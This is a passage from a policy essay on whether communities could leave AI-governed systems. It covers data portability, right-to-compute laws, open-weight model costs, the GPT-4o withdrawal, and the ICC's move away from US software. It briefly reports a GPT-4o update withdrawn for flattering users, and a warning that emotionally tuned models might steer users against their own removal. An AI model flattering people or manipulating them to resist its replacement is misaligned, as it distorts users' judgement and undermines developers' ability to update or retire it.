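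According to IAPP's *Data portability in the EU*, legislators who created the right to data portability were thinking mainly of social networks and cloud storage, and wanted to stop users from becoming tied to one supplier. The right applies only to data people provided themselves, and only when the organisation processes it by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. It does not cover the work of public authorities, so a benefit claimant could not use it to take her file to another agency.

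European regulators count a service's records of someone's behaviour as data that person provided, but not the conclusions the service draws from them. This makes it unclear how much of an AI assistant's memory a user can take with her. She can clearly take her own words, but if the assistant has noted that she gets anxious about money, the company could argue that the note is an inference and refuse to hand it over.

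The member states' position on the Digital Omnibus could also affect people who leave a service together. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that organisations could treat a request as excessive if they can show an abusive intention, for example when someone sends many similar requests solely to cause harm. This would not affect someone who only wanted her files, but a company might try the argument against hundreds of users who all asked for their data on the same day as a protest.

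The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, helps customers who rent computing power or software over the internet (cloud services) switch providers. Providers must remove obstacles to switching, may require no more than two months' notice, and may not charge for the switch itself from 12 January 2027. Providers of basic infrastructure must also help the customer achieve "functional equivalence", meaning that the features both services share give comparable results after the move. A community that ran an open-weight model on rented machines could benefit from these rules.

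The Commission's proposal would give selected companies and services temporary relief from some of these duties, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*. Even when the duties apply in full, they don't guarantee a successful move. *The Substitution Escrow Threshold* (2026) points out that a customer must still find out whether a supposedly compatible service can do the job she needs done.

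The Digital Markets Act applies to a few very large firms that the Commission designates as gatekeepers. Gatekeepers must give users free and continuous access to their data, including the data they generate by using the service. Their messaging services must also work with rival apps that request it. In November 2025 Meta began opening WhatsApp in Europe to users of two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket.

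This duty may matter more to people who leave than any right to a file, because it lets them keep talking to those who stay. In the invented town of 1,000, such contact greatly reduced the number of people who had to leave together. But the duty covers only messaging, and WhatsApp users have to opt in.

### Running one's own computer

People can depend less on any provider if they own the machines. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) directly protects this ownership by requiring any government restriction on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Act defines these resources very broadly, including hardware, software, networks and machine learning.

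This test is strict because a compelling interest must be one of the highest order that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The Act's examples are preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, stopping nuisances caused by data centres, and requiring a risk plan for critical infrastructure that AI controls. A county that banned all home servers because a few were noisy would probably fail the test, since it could limit the noise instead. Limits on dangerous uses of compute are harder to judge because they involve the safety of others.

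The Act binds only Montana's state and local governments. Any federal restriction would still apply, as would patents and copyrights, so nobody gains a right to copy a company's model. Chip makers may still refuse to sell, and power companies may still charge what their regulators allow. In Hohfeld's terms, Montanans have a claim against interference from their own state but no claim to help, such as being given a computer. A family that can't afford a machine able to run a capable model can therefore do much less with the right than a data-centre owner can.

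The protection may also be weaker than it sounds. The legislature declared that a right to own computing tools follows from the property and free-speech clauses of Montana's constitution, but that is for the courts to decide. The Act protects only "lawful purposes", and later legislators could outlaw a particular use or repeal the Act. It is therefore likely to restrain counties and state agencies more than the legislature.

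A constitutional amendment would be harder to undo, and New Hampshire considered one providing that individuals' right to use computational resources "shall not be infringed". A House committee voted 17 to 0 against it and the House rejected it on 7 January 2026, according to the New Hampshire General Court's record for *relating to the right to compute* (2025). Citizens Count's *Protect right to own and use computing resources* (2026) notes that a separate bill resembling Montana's went to further study and did not become law.

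### One shop and one way to pay

A right to refuse matters most when people need a service and have only one supplier. The best evidence of what can happen without an alternative comes from the Indian state of Jharkhand, where poor families buy subsidised grain from ration shops. The state began requiring shops to check buyers' fingerprints against Aadhaar, India's national identity database, before handing over the grain. It wanted to stop shopkeepers from recording false sales and selling the grain elsewhere.

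Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the identity checks in a randomised experiment covering about 15 million beneficiaries. Across 132 sub-districts, they compared those randomly chosen to introduce the checks first with those still waiting. The checks alone did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing. They made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average beneficiary, and those who had not previously registered an ID received 10% less.

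Jharkhand's system used simple identity matching, not AI. The experiment did not test a reliable manual procedure at every shop, so it cannot show how much of the loss one would have prevented. It does show that a compulsory check can deprive people of food they are entitled to, even when the check fails in its main purpose. Those people could not choose a shop that still used the old method, and few could have done without the grain.

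The state later used the electronic sales records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. Much less grain then went missing, but people also received less. In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and others complain that summaries of the study implied it had experimental evidence that the checks reduced losses, when it had none. This dispute does not affect the finding about unregistered people, which came from the randomised comparison.

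### An export and a usable move

Researchers have tested the right to take one's data more directly. *Data Portability between Online Services* (Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an ordinary user could get a file from one service and load it into another. Three of those researchers extended the work in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Corporate Data Portability Practices Across Industries* (Syrmoudis, Mager and Grossklags, 2024), sending yearly requests to 129 services between 2020 and 2022. Where they needed new accounts, they spent several weeks filling them with invented data so that they could check whether the services returned all of it.

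Many services sent data, but it was often incomplete or in a format that other software could not easily read. In 2020, 31% fully complied, followed by 29% in 2021 and 33% in 2022. Only 16% fully complied in all three years, and 53% never did. Popular services complied more often than obscure ones, perhaps because they received more requests. Services that tracked their visitors heavily complied less often.

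To move their data, people also need a service that will import it. Of the 137 services whose import options the team examined, 70% offered no way to import data in 2020 and only 8% offered imports for all their main functions. These figures hardly changed later. If export compliance and import options were unrelated, only about 9% of pairs of services would have had a compliant export from one and any import option at the other, and many of those imports would have been partial or in the wrong format.

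The sample was not representative, and it predates the spread of AI assistants. Exports can also be dangerous if they are too easy to get. Each year, between 21 and 30 services sent the data without checking anything except the email address the request came from, so someone who broke into a person's email could have collected much of that person's other data.

AI may make exported files more useful. An export from a large platform can run to gigabytes that no ordinary person could interpret. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, had 15 people download their records and give them to AI agents on their own computers. The agents had to pick out what each person had later bought on Amazon from a list that included 40 other products. With Amazon records alone, at least one real purchase appeared in an agent's top five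 picks 86.6% of the time, and adding Google records raised this to 90%. The improvement was small, but the agents could read both sets of files without anyone converting them to a common format.

That study shows that exported data can contain useful information, but it does not test whether people can replace a service. The participants also needed an AI company's model to interpret the files, so they swapped some dependence on one firm for dependence on another.

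*Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) models how the difficulty of moving elsewhere affects developers who build AI agents on someone else's platform. A developer might spend months connecting an agent that orders supplies for businesses to suppliers, testing it and building up a record of completed tasks. The platform can then raise its fees, because much of this work would be worthless elsewhere. A developer who expects this will invest less from the start.

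Let *p* be the share of her record that the old platform lets her take, and *q* the share that a new platform recognises. For each unit of work she invests, she can earn *r* = *r*₀ + *μpq* elsewhere, where *r*₀ is the value of skills and code she could take anyway and *μ* is the extra value of a record that both platforms honour in full. Investing *e* units costs her *ce*²/2. In the basic model, the old platform later takes everything above what she could earn elsewhere, so she chooses *e* to maximise *re* − *ce*²/2, which gives *e* = *r*/*c*. The table uses Xie's illustrative values of *r*₀ = 0.8, *μ* = 2 and *c* = 4.

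| Share of the record exported | Share the new platform recognises | Outside earnings per unit of work | Work invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| All | None | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| All | Half | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| All | All | 2.8 | 0.70 |

Article 20 of the GDPR obliges a service to release a user's data but does not oblige a new service to accept it, so even a complete export is little help in switching if no other platform recognises it. A driver with thousands of good ratings could download them all and still start with none on a rival app.

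The new platform may have good reason to be cautious, because a record could be forged, out of date, or about an agent that ran on a different model. Xie suggests that records state who issued them, which task and model version they cover, and when they expire. Both platforms also have to pay to make transfers work, and neither gains anything unless the other pays too, so each may wait indefinitely for the other, much like the residents of the invented town. A shared standard or an agreement to recognise each other's records could solve this.

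Xie does not conclude that firms should have to release everything. Exports can expose passwords and other people's private information, and rivals can exploit work done on the first platform. The model also concerns businesses that calculate their returns. Someone who tells an assistant about her divorce isn't really making an investment decision, but she too loses the benefit of what she said if the next assistant cannot use it.

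### Moving an AI's memory

Stanger's observation that people lose months of conversations when they change assistants is now only partly true. Anthropic, for example, lets new Claude users ask their old assistant for a summary of what it has stored about them and paste it into Claude. This moves some facts, but the old company's model writes the summary, and users may not notice what it leaves out. They also lose the many small, unwritten adjustments in how they and the old assistant worked together.

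A more thorough method keeps the agent's memory away from the AI company from the start. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source system called Enoch, in which the user holds the agent's identity, memory and code and rents only the model. To move the agent to a new model, Enoch stops the old copy from taking new work, saves its state, checks that the files are intact and connects them to the new model. It then loads the memory into a fresh session and resumes any unfinished tasks.

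Stopping the old copy matters because otherwise both copies might answer the same email or pay the same bill. Enoch can stop it only where the programs and services involved cooperate. If the old copy still had working passwords and ignored the rules, the user would have to cancel the passwords.

Zhao and Zhao moved one agent between machines, between chat apps, and from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude. In another, supervised test, an agent completed five round trips between Codex and a system called Muse, each on the first attempt, and kept its memory and task records. But the tests did not establish that an agent behaves the same way after a move, which is what many users would care about most.

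### When the model itself disappears

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and did not reverse the decision. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

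*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the first protest through 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. About 13% of the posts described dependence on the model for work or similar tasks, and 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. Many writers were angry about losing the choice of model, although they kept their accounts and could still use ChatGPT.

A larger study, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), covers both removals. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts and used another OpenAI model to classify them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Only 2% of all classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives or how to switch to them. These percentages are approximate because the checks on the classification are still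 preliminary.

Both studies looked only at people who posted under the protest's hashtag, so they cannot show how many users felt the same way. They also do not establish that the replacements were worse. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the common complaint that newer models had lost their empathy and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions might lead them to oppose its removal. Some of the attachment may therefore have come from the product's design, though that would not have made the loss less painful.

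Article 20 could give these users their conversations, but that could not have solved their problem, because a different model would write the next reply. Lai describes earlier research by Jaime Banks on the closure of a companion app called Soulmate. Banks found that users who thought of their companion as portable tried to recreate it on another service, while others thought of it as tied to the app and grieved as if it had died. A data export would help the first group much more than the second.

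The law could instead require companies to keep old models available for a minimum period. Xie compares portability with promises of this kind, which protect people's investments but make it harder for a platform to adapt. Keeping old models running would use computing capacity for a shrinking number of customers and might preserve known faults. OpenAI withdrew one update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people too much. A longer notice period would cost less and give people time to finish projects and test other models, though those who wanted GPT-4o itself would still lose it.

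About 3.5% of the posts that made a demand asked for long-term preservation or independent use, including publication of the model's weights. None of the laws described here would require OpenAI to publish them. If OpenAI had published the weights, it could still have closed its own service, but people who had downloaded the model and had hardware able to run it could have kept using it.

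## What would a community need in order to live outside the system?

Even with the model's weights and a computer to run them on, GPT-4o's users would have needed electricity and someone who could repair the computer. A community leaving an AI-governed system would need much more, starting with food. No modern town makes everything it uses, so it matters which supplies the community could make or store, who could cut off the others, and how long it would have to find replacements. Whether anyone owes the community help is a separate, moral question.

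### What a town could make, store or only buy

The table applies these questions to an imaginary town of 10,000 people. The times are rough estimates that assume the town already has farmland and solar panels, and that outsiders refuse to deal with it but do not attack it.

| Layer | How the town could get it | Who could cut it off | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Buy or rent it | The state, a landlord, creditors | Indefinitely, if courts protect the title |
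| Energy | Make electricity, store fuel, buy equipment | Grid operator, fuel and parts suppliers | Grid power stops at once; the town's own panels last 25 years, its batteries 10 to 15 |
| Food | Make most of it, store grain | Suppliers of fertiliser, seed and fuel | A year or more with a grain reserve |
| Health care | Run a clinic, share a hospital, buy drugs | Drug makers, hospitals, insurers | Weeks to two years, depending on the drug |
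| Chips | Only buy them | Chip makers and exporting states | Five to ten years, in falling numbers |
| Connectivity | Make a local network, buy the outside link | Carriers, satellite firms, domain registries | The outside link stops at once; the local network lasts for years |
| AI models | Store copies, share improvements | Developers, for new versions only | As long as the chips |
| Data | Make, store and share it | Whoever holds the only copy | Indefinitely with backups, though it goes out of date |
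| Identity and payments | Make them for local use | Banks, card networks, states | Outside payments stop at once |
| Security | Run a police force, share defence, buy software updates | Allies and software suppliers | Unrepaired software may be unsafe within weeks |
| Skilled people | Train them, share them, hire them | Border officials, better-paying employers | Until they retire or leave |

Land is fairly safe to own because nobody can switch it off from a distance, though a state can tax or take it. Solar panels also keep working without their maker's cooperation. The weak points are the batteries and the inverters, which convert the panels' output for ordinary use. Both wear out sooner than the panels, and a small town could hardly manufacture either.

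Food is relatively easy to store. Someone living mostly on grain needs about 270 kilograms a year, so a town of 10,000 people would need 2,700 tonnes. At $250 a tonne, a year's reserve would cost about $675,000. Growing that much each year would take 900 hectares at three tonnes a hectare. A diet of mostly grain is only for emergencies, though, and yields would fall if the town could no longer buy fertiliser.

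Medicine is harder. In a rich country, a town of this size has around 50 people with type 1 diabetes, who can die within days or weeks without insulin. Refrigerated insulin keeps for about two years and takes up little space, but the town could not easily make its own. The town therefore buys some of its most critical supplies in very small amounts.

A community could not make its own AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and a new factory costs well over $10 billion. Either company, or a government with power over it, could stop the supply. Chips the community already had would keep working, so the loss would be gradual.

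The town would lose its outside connections much sooner. In Catalonia, residents, firms and local governments have built a shared network called Guifi.net with tens of thousands of connection points, but it still needs commercial carriers to reach the wider internet. If carriers refused to serve the town, its residents could message only one another.

Even people who run their own online services depend on banks and domain registries, the bodies that keep web addresses working. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* describes what happened to Autistici/Inventati, an Italian web-hosting collective. In August 2026 the US State Department designated it a terrorist group, accusing it of running digital infrastructure for violent far-left militants. Italy had not done so. The collective lost its PayPal account, its web address and its account at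 an Italian bank, and within days it announced it was closing. It feared legal and financial consequences for people close to it.

A town could issue identity cards and keep a ledger of its residents' debts, but these would work outside the town only if outsiders accepted them. According to Cybernews, American card schemes handled more than 60% of card transactions in the European Union in 2022. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge in The Hague, lost her credit cards after the United States sanctioned her in 2025, even though the cards came from the Netherlands and Canada.

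A community could store data cheaply, since the text of the English Wikipedia fits on a phone, and so does a detailed map of most countries. Land titles and medical records matter more, and the old system may hold the only copies, so residents would have to get copies of them before leaving.

Software needs constant repair. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that an AI model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. A town that stopped getting updates would be exposed to every flaw the rest of the world had repaired. It could disconnect its most important machines from the internet, but it would lose whatever they did online. It would have to rely on courts and allies for protection against an army.

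A community that uses free software still needs skilled people. ZenDiS, a German state-funded centre, develops openDesk, an open-source office suite whose code anyone may use and change. Gerke reports in *Deutsche Office-Alternative kann sich vor Aufträgen kaum retten* that ZenDiS had issued licences for more than 200,000 workplaces but could not handle much of the previous year's demand because it had too few staff. It now relies on outside firms to install the software and support customers. A small town might have only one or two people who could do this work, and they might move away.

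### Living without AI

A community could avoid some of these problems by doing without AI. The Amish are the best-known group that decides together which technologies to accept. About 400,000 of them live in North America. Each church district, usually of 20 to 40 families, sets its own rules, and most keep homes off the public electricity grid and forbid members to own cars.

The Amish still buy a great deal from outside. Many workshops run on diesel engines and compressed air, and families may have propane refrigerators, batteries and solar panels. They pay neighbours to drive them. They use ordinary hospitals, and since many refuse commercial insurance, their churches often help with the bills. They pay for all this by selling furniture, milk and building work to outsiders.

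These customers can influence which technologies the Amish adopt. The sociologist Donald Kraybill recounts that in the late 1960s, dairies wanted Amish farmers in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, to cool their milk in refrigerated tanks. The bishops agreed, but insisted that the farmers use diesel engines and batteries instead of grid electricity, and that the dairies not collect milk on Sundays. The bishops could set these conditions partly because the dairies wanted the milk.

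The Amish show that people can refuse particular technologies for generations while trading with a society that uses them. They are weaker evidence that a community could survive being cut off from that society, because they rely on American roads, courts and hospitals. In a future where AI designed medicines and approved payments, a town without AI would still be buying what AI produced. Its suppliers might also accept orders only through an AI assistant, whereas the Amish can still telephone a feed merchant.

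### How good are the models a community could keep?

A community that wanted AI without depending on an AI company could download an open-weight model, though it would be somewhat weaker than the best models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. The average difference in scores was similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

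Open-weight models appear to lag further behind closed ones on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and estimates a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones, possibly because some of the public questions were in the models' training data. Kimi K3.1 Pro also trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index, another collection of tests, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Depending on the test, open-weight models trail by roughly three to ten months.

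A town could easily accept that lag when using AI to translate letters, teach children or work out why a pump has failed. The lag would matter more if outsiders used better AI against the town, for example to break into its computers. It would also grow if the town were cut off from new models. After two years without them, the town would be more than two years behind if progress elsewhere continued at the same pace.

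The town could not make developers keep publishing their weights, or stop governments from restricting publication because some open-weight models are dangerous. Several developers in different countries currently publish weights. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its Large 4 model in the same week that Moonshot released those of K3.1 Pro.

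Downloading a model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around three trillion parameters and needs very powerful hardware, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it would need about 1,500 gigabytes of memory. The 120-billion-parameter model that Stanger expects people to run at home would need about 60 gigabytes. Calling that model close to the frontier seems generous when Kimi, the leading open-weight model, is about 25 times larger, although small models have improved quickly.

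Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, went on sale in 2025 for about $4,000. It can run a 120-billion-parameter model at a few dozen tokens (word fragments) a second. At 40 tokens a second, it would generate 50,000 tokens in 21 minutes, so one machine could serve a family with ordinary needs, though it could not run K3.1 Pro.

### What would AI cost a town of 10,000?

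Suppose each resident uses 50,000 tokens a day, counting both input and output. The town then needs 500 million tokens a day, or about 5,800 a second on average. Most people are awake at the same hours, so suppose demand peaks at four times the average, or about 23,000 tokens a second.

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published figures for running its 671-billion-parameter models. Each server, with eight Nvidia H800 chips, wrote about 14,800 tokens a second and read several times faster. DeepSeek spread the writing over groups of 18 servers, which is much more efficient than using a few, so a town's servers would probably be slower. At DeepSeek's speed, two servers could meet the town's peak demand even if the model had to write every token. If each server managed a quarter of that speed, or 3,700 tokens a second, the town would need seven, plus a spare.

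A comparable server cost around $350,000 in 2025 and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. With 30% more for cooling, eight of them would need 106 kilowatts. Running at full power all year, they would use about 930,000 kilowatt-hours, as much as nearly 90 American homes. To run them on solar power, the town would need about a hectare of panels and large batteries for the night.

The table also gives an estimate for a model as big as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would not fit in one such server's memory. This estimate assumes that the servers work in pairs and that each runs at half the speed, which is a guess.

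| | 671 billion parameters | Three trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per second by each server | 3,700 | 1,850 |
| Servers, including spares | 8 | 16 |
| Power, including cooling | 106 kW | 212 kW |
| Yearly cost of servers that last five years | $560,000 | $1,120,000 |
| Electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour | $139,000 | $279,000 |
| Four technicians at $100,000 each | $400,000 | $400,000 |
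| Total per year | $1.1 million | $1.8 million |
| Total per resident | $110 | $180 |

The smaller model would cost each resident about $9 a month, which many people already pay for a streaming service. A large provider would charge far less for the same work. In late 2025 DeepSeek charged 42 cents per million tokens generated by its V3.2 model, so a year's supply of 182.5 billion tokens would cost about $77,000. The town would pay about $1 million a year more to run its own model, partly because most of its servers would stand idle outside peak hours. It could recover some of that by renting them to other communities at night.

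The result depends heavily on how people use AI. An allowance of 50,000 tokens covers a lot of conversation, but an AI agent that works on a task for hours can use millions. If each resident used a million a day, the community would need about 125 servers and 1.7 megawatts of power under the same assumptions, at a cost of over $1,000 per resident a year. A larger installation would run more efficiently, so the real figures might be lower.

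The town could adapt a downloaded model to its own records, but it could not train a leading one. The main training run for DeepSeek's 2024 model, V3, took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Eight servers with 64 chips in total provide 560,000 chip-hours a year, so repeating that run would take five years, and the residents would have no AI during that time. The leading models of 2026 need much more computation than V3 did.

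The town also could not replace chips that failed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips for 54 days, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the work more than 200 times. If each interruption meant a broken chip, about 9% of the chips would break each year. At that rate, 40 of the town's 64 chips would still work after five years. Those 40 could no longer meet the evening peak, but they could handle three times the average demand, so residents would mostly notice slower answers. Old chips may fail more often, and fans and power supplies break too, so ten years of service would be a good result.

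### Sharing AI with other communities

A town that could not afford eight servers might use a public AI service or join a federation like Stanger's, in which public libraries would be the main hosts. The United States has about 9,000 public libraries with 17,000 outlets, and they already share catalogues and lend each other books without a company controlling the network.

She estimates that the founding group would cost about $10 million per institution over three years, and the full network $50 billion to $75 billion over five. She compares this with the roughly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies are expected to spend on infrastructure in 2026 alone. She offers the calculations behind her estimates only on request, so her article doesn't show how much of the money would go to chips, staff or buildings.

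If 9,000 libraries split the cost of the full network evenly, each would pay $1.1 million to $1.7 million a year, close to the cost of the imaginary town's own servers. But an American library serves nearly 38,000 people on average, so the cost per person would be only $30 to $45 a year. A federation could also share technicians and keep serving a town whose own machines had broken.

The other members of a federation could expel the town, and the federation would still buy its chips from the same few manufacturers. A public service has a similar drawback if people want to leave the government that runs it. After a complete cut-off, a town with its own servers would still have AI, but the service would slowly get worse. A town that relied on somebody else's servers would lose its AI the same day.

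Keeping a local copy of the shared model would reduce that danger. In September 2025, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model they had trained on a public supercomputer. They published its weights and documented its training data. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good home computer. A community could therefore use a public service for everyday work and switch to its own copy if the service ended.

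### The International Criminal Court

No town has left an AI-governed system, but some organisations have had to find out how much they depend on outside technology. One is the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which prosecutes war crimes and crimes against humanity. On 6 February 2025, President Trump authorised sanctions against people involved in the court's investigations of Americans and citizens of US allies such as Israel. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned.

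The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider, according to JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. Microsoft's president denied that the company had stopped serving the Court, so it remains unclear who closed the account. On 31 October 2025 the Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk. The change covers about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform*.

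Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reports that by 25 September 2026 the International Criminal Court was using openDesk instead of Microsoft's software. The switch had taken up to eleven months from the announcement. The Court had also made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance, and had paid salaries months in advance.

Office programs were probably the easiest part to replace, and replacing them still leaves in place the systems that the prosecutor's office uses for evidence. According to JusticeInfo, the office reviews evidence in cloud software from Relativity, a Chicago company, under a five-year contract from 2022 worth $2.5 million. It stores evidence with another company, based in Boston.

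On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. According to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*, Americans may no longer deal with the Court unless a licence or exemption allows it. One licence covers ordinary operations such as salaries, rent and insurance, and it expires on 7 April 2027. Another lets American firms continue to supply internet services, cloud storage, cybersecurity and business software, with no end date. The United States has therefore not ordered a general shutdown of the Court's technology, which is mainly what the Court was guarding against when it changed its office software.

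The main licence also gives Washington a bargaining tool. According to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026), the State Department said the 180 days would give member countries time to make progress on American concerns. The department may adjust the licence depending on what they do.

Buying from European firms has not fully protected the Court either. In September, CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, had given up its contracts with the Court amid fears of American sanctions. Foreign companies risk sanctions if they give material support to someone on the American sanctions list. Even a sympathetic local supplier might have to choose between dropping a town as a customer and risking sanctions.

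By December 2026, banking had become the International Criminal Court's most pressing problem, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*. Diplomats were discussing whether the European Central Bank could handle the Court's money. A medical care project for victims was more than a year behind because a partner organisation had withdrawn. The Court's draft budget for 2027 sets aside just over €1 million to keep its computer systems running, including by moving to services outside American jurisdiction, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026). The Court can also draw on a €10 million reserve. An isolated town would have far more trouble finding a bank than the Court, which has 125 member countries to help it.

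### Schleswig-Holstein

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein changed its software under much easier conditions, because nobody was threatening to cut it off. Its government wanted to stop depending on Microsoft. By late 2025 it had moved almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration to LibreOffice, a free office suite, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. The remaining 20% used specialist programs that worked only with Microsoft's software.

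The state expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off costs of €9 million that year. *Open Source* (Schrödter, 2026), a presentation by the minister in charge, dates the €15 million saving to 2025. Neither figure covers the full cost, which includes staff time. Change managers worked more than 16,000 hours between January and August 2025, equivalent to roughly 15 full-time staff, according to slides published by DIHK, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry. Moving to a new email system involved 41,500 mailboxes and about 2,000 reported incidents.

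An opposition politician, Kianusch Stender, told a newspaper that far fewer than 80% of employees could work properly with the new programs. A later survey of 2,700 state employees (t3n, *So viele der Beschäftigten sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv*, 2026) gives his claim some support. ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) reports that 49% had a positive view of open source. Four open-source companies with an interest in a good result, including suppliers of the new software, commissioned the survey.

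The state continued, and by September 2026 it had replaced Windows with Linux, a free operating system, for more than 200 people in the state chancellery, leaving about 20 workplaces on Windows, according to Hardwareluxx's *Kein Windows mehr*. It provided training videos and helped staff at their desks. Deutschlandfunk's *Schleswig-Holsteins Staatskanzleichef Schrödter fordert mehr digitale Resilienz* (2026) reports that after a worldwide Microsoft outage in November, Schrödter acknowledged the technical difficulties but said that the state was now more independent.

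In a much smaller attempt, a Danish ministry moved 38 employees to Collabora, a British open-source suite, in the summer of 2025 and ended the pilot in February 2026. Some of them had complained of formatting errors and blank pages, according to Cybernews' *Denmark quietly drops open-source Microsoft Office alternative after users complain*. Ministries can return to Microsoft if a change goes badly, but a community that had lost its supplier could not go back, so it would do better to test the replacement while the old service still worked.

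### Securing the supply

Governments could require companies to keep serving communities that leave. A common carrier is a business, such as a railway or telephone company, that must serve everyone on reasonable terms. If the same duty covered electricity, internet links, payments and cloud computing, suppliers could not refuse to serve a town for rejecting their AI. Current law provides only some of this protection. A US appeals court ruled in January 2025 that the federal regulator could not treat broadband companies as common carriers. EU law gives consumers, but not towns or cooperatives, a right to a basic bank account.

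Such a duty should include a long notice period. If the Court needed close to eleven months to change its office software, the 180 days in its main American licence would have been too short. Schleswig-Holstein's experience suggests that a larger organisation with many specialist programs needs several years.

A government can also order companies to cut off service, whatever their ordinary duties. The EU has a "blocking statute" that forbids European firms to obey certain foreign sanctions. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli Iran's German branch. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the statute could void such a cancellation, but that judges must consider whether continuing the service would cost the company too much. According to National Law Review, Belgium has called for EU blocking measures against the sanctions on the International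 Criminal Court. A blocking statute helps a community only if a government is willing to use it on the community's behalf.

Public compute would give communities an alternative to commercial suppliers. Legal rights to own computers, such as Montana's, protect machines a town already has but don't supply any. At the speed DeepSeek reported, a public centre with 1,000 servers could meet the peak demand of more than 600 towns like the imaginary one. The law could fix each town's share so that officials couldn't reduce it to punish dissent. Towns could also spread their shares over centres in two or three countries, so that no single government could cut them off completely.

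Stockpiles give a community time to respond when these arrangements fail. Switzerland requires importers to hold several months' supply of staple foods, fuels and some medicines. The imaginary town could store a year's grain for about $675,000, two extra servers for $700,000, and several open-weight models for the price of a few disks. Insulin expires, so the clinic would have to use the oldest first and keep replacing it. Stocks should be largest where running out does the most harm and a new supplier takes longest to find, so the town should fill its medicine store before it buys a ninth server.

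## May a community leave together and govern itself?

A town with its own food and servers would still stand on land that some state governs. If its people stay there and stop obeying the state, they take part of its territory, which a person who emigrates does not do. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer argues that any defence of secession has to justify taking this territory. If each of 600 villagers may leave, then all 600 may emigrate, but it does not follow that they may take the village's land out of the state's control.

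Seceding communities also take along people who would rather stay. If 60% of a region's adults vote to leave, the other 40% come under a new government even though they still live in the same place. The region's neighbours also face a new border, which may cross a river or power line they depend on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* uses Hohfeld's distinction between liberties and claims. A group may be at liberty to secede without having a claim that obliges other states not to interfere. Philosophers disagree mainly about when a group has such a claim against a state that refuses to let it leave. Hardly anyone could think the claim is absolute, since a secession that started a large war might harm far more people than it freed.

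### Three theories and one region

Imagine a region of two million people in a state of 20 million. The national parliament has handed taxes, benefits, planning and policing to an AI system, and has changed the constitution so that voters can't reverse this at a later election. The system makes few mistakes, keeps to the law and treats the region no worse than anywhere else. People can appeal against its decisions, but they can't replace it. Sixty per cent of the region's adults want the region to leave the state and be governed by officials they can vote out. No such state exists, so the case can only test arguments.

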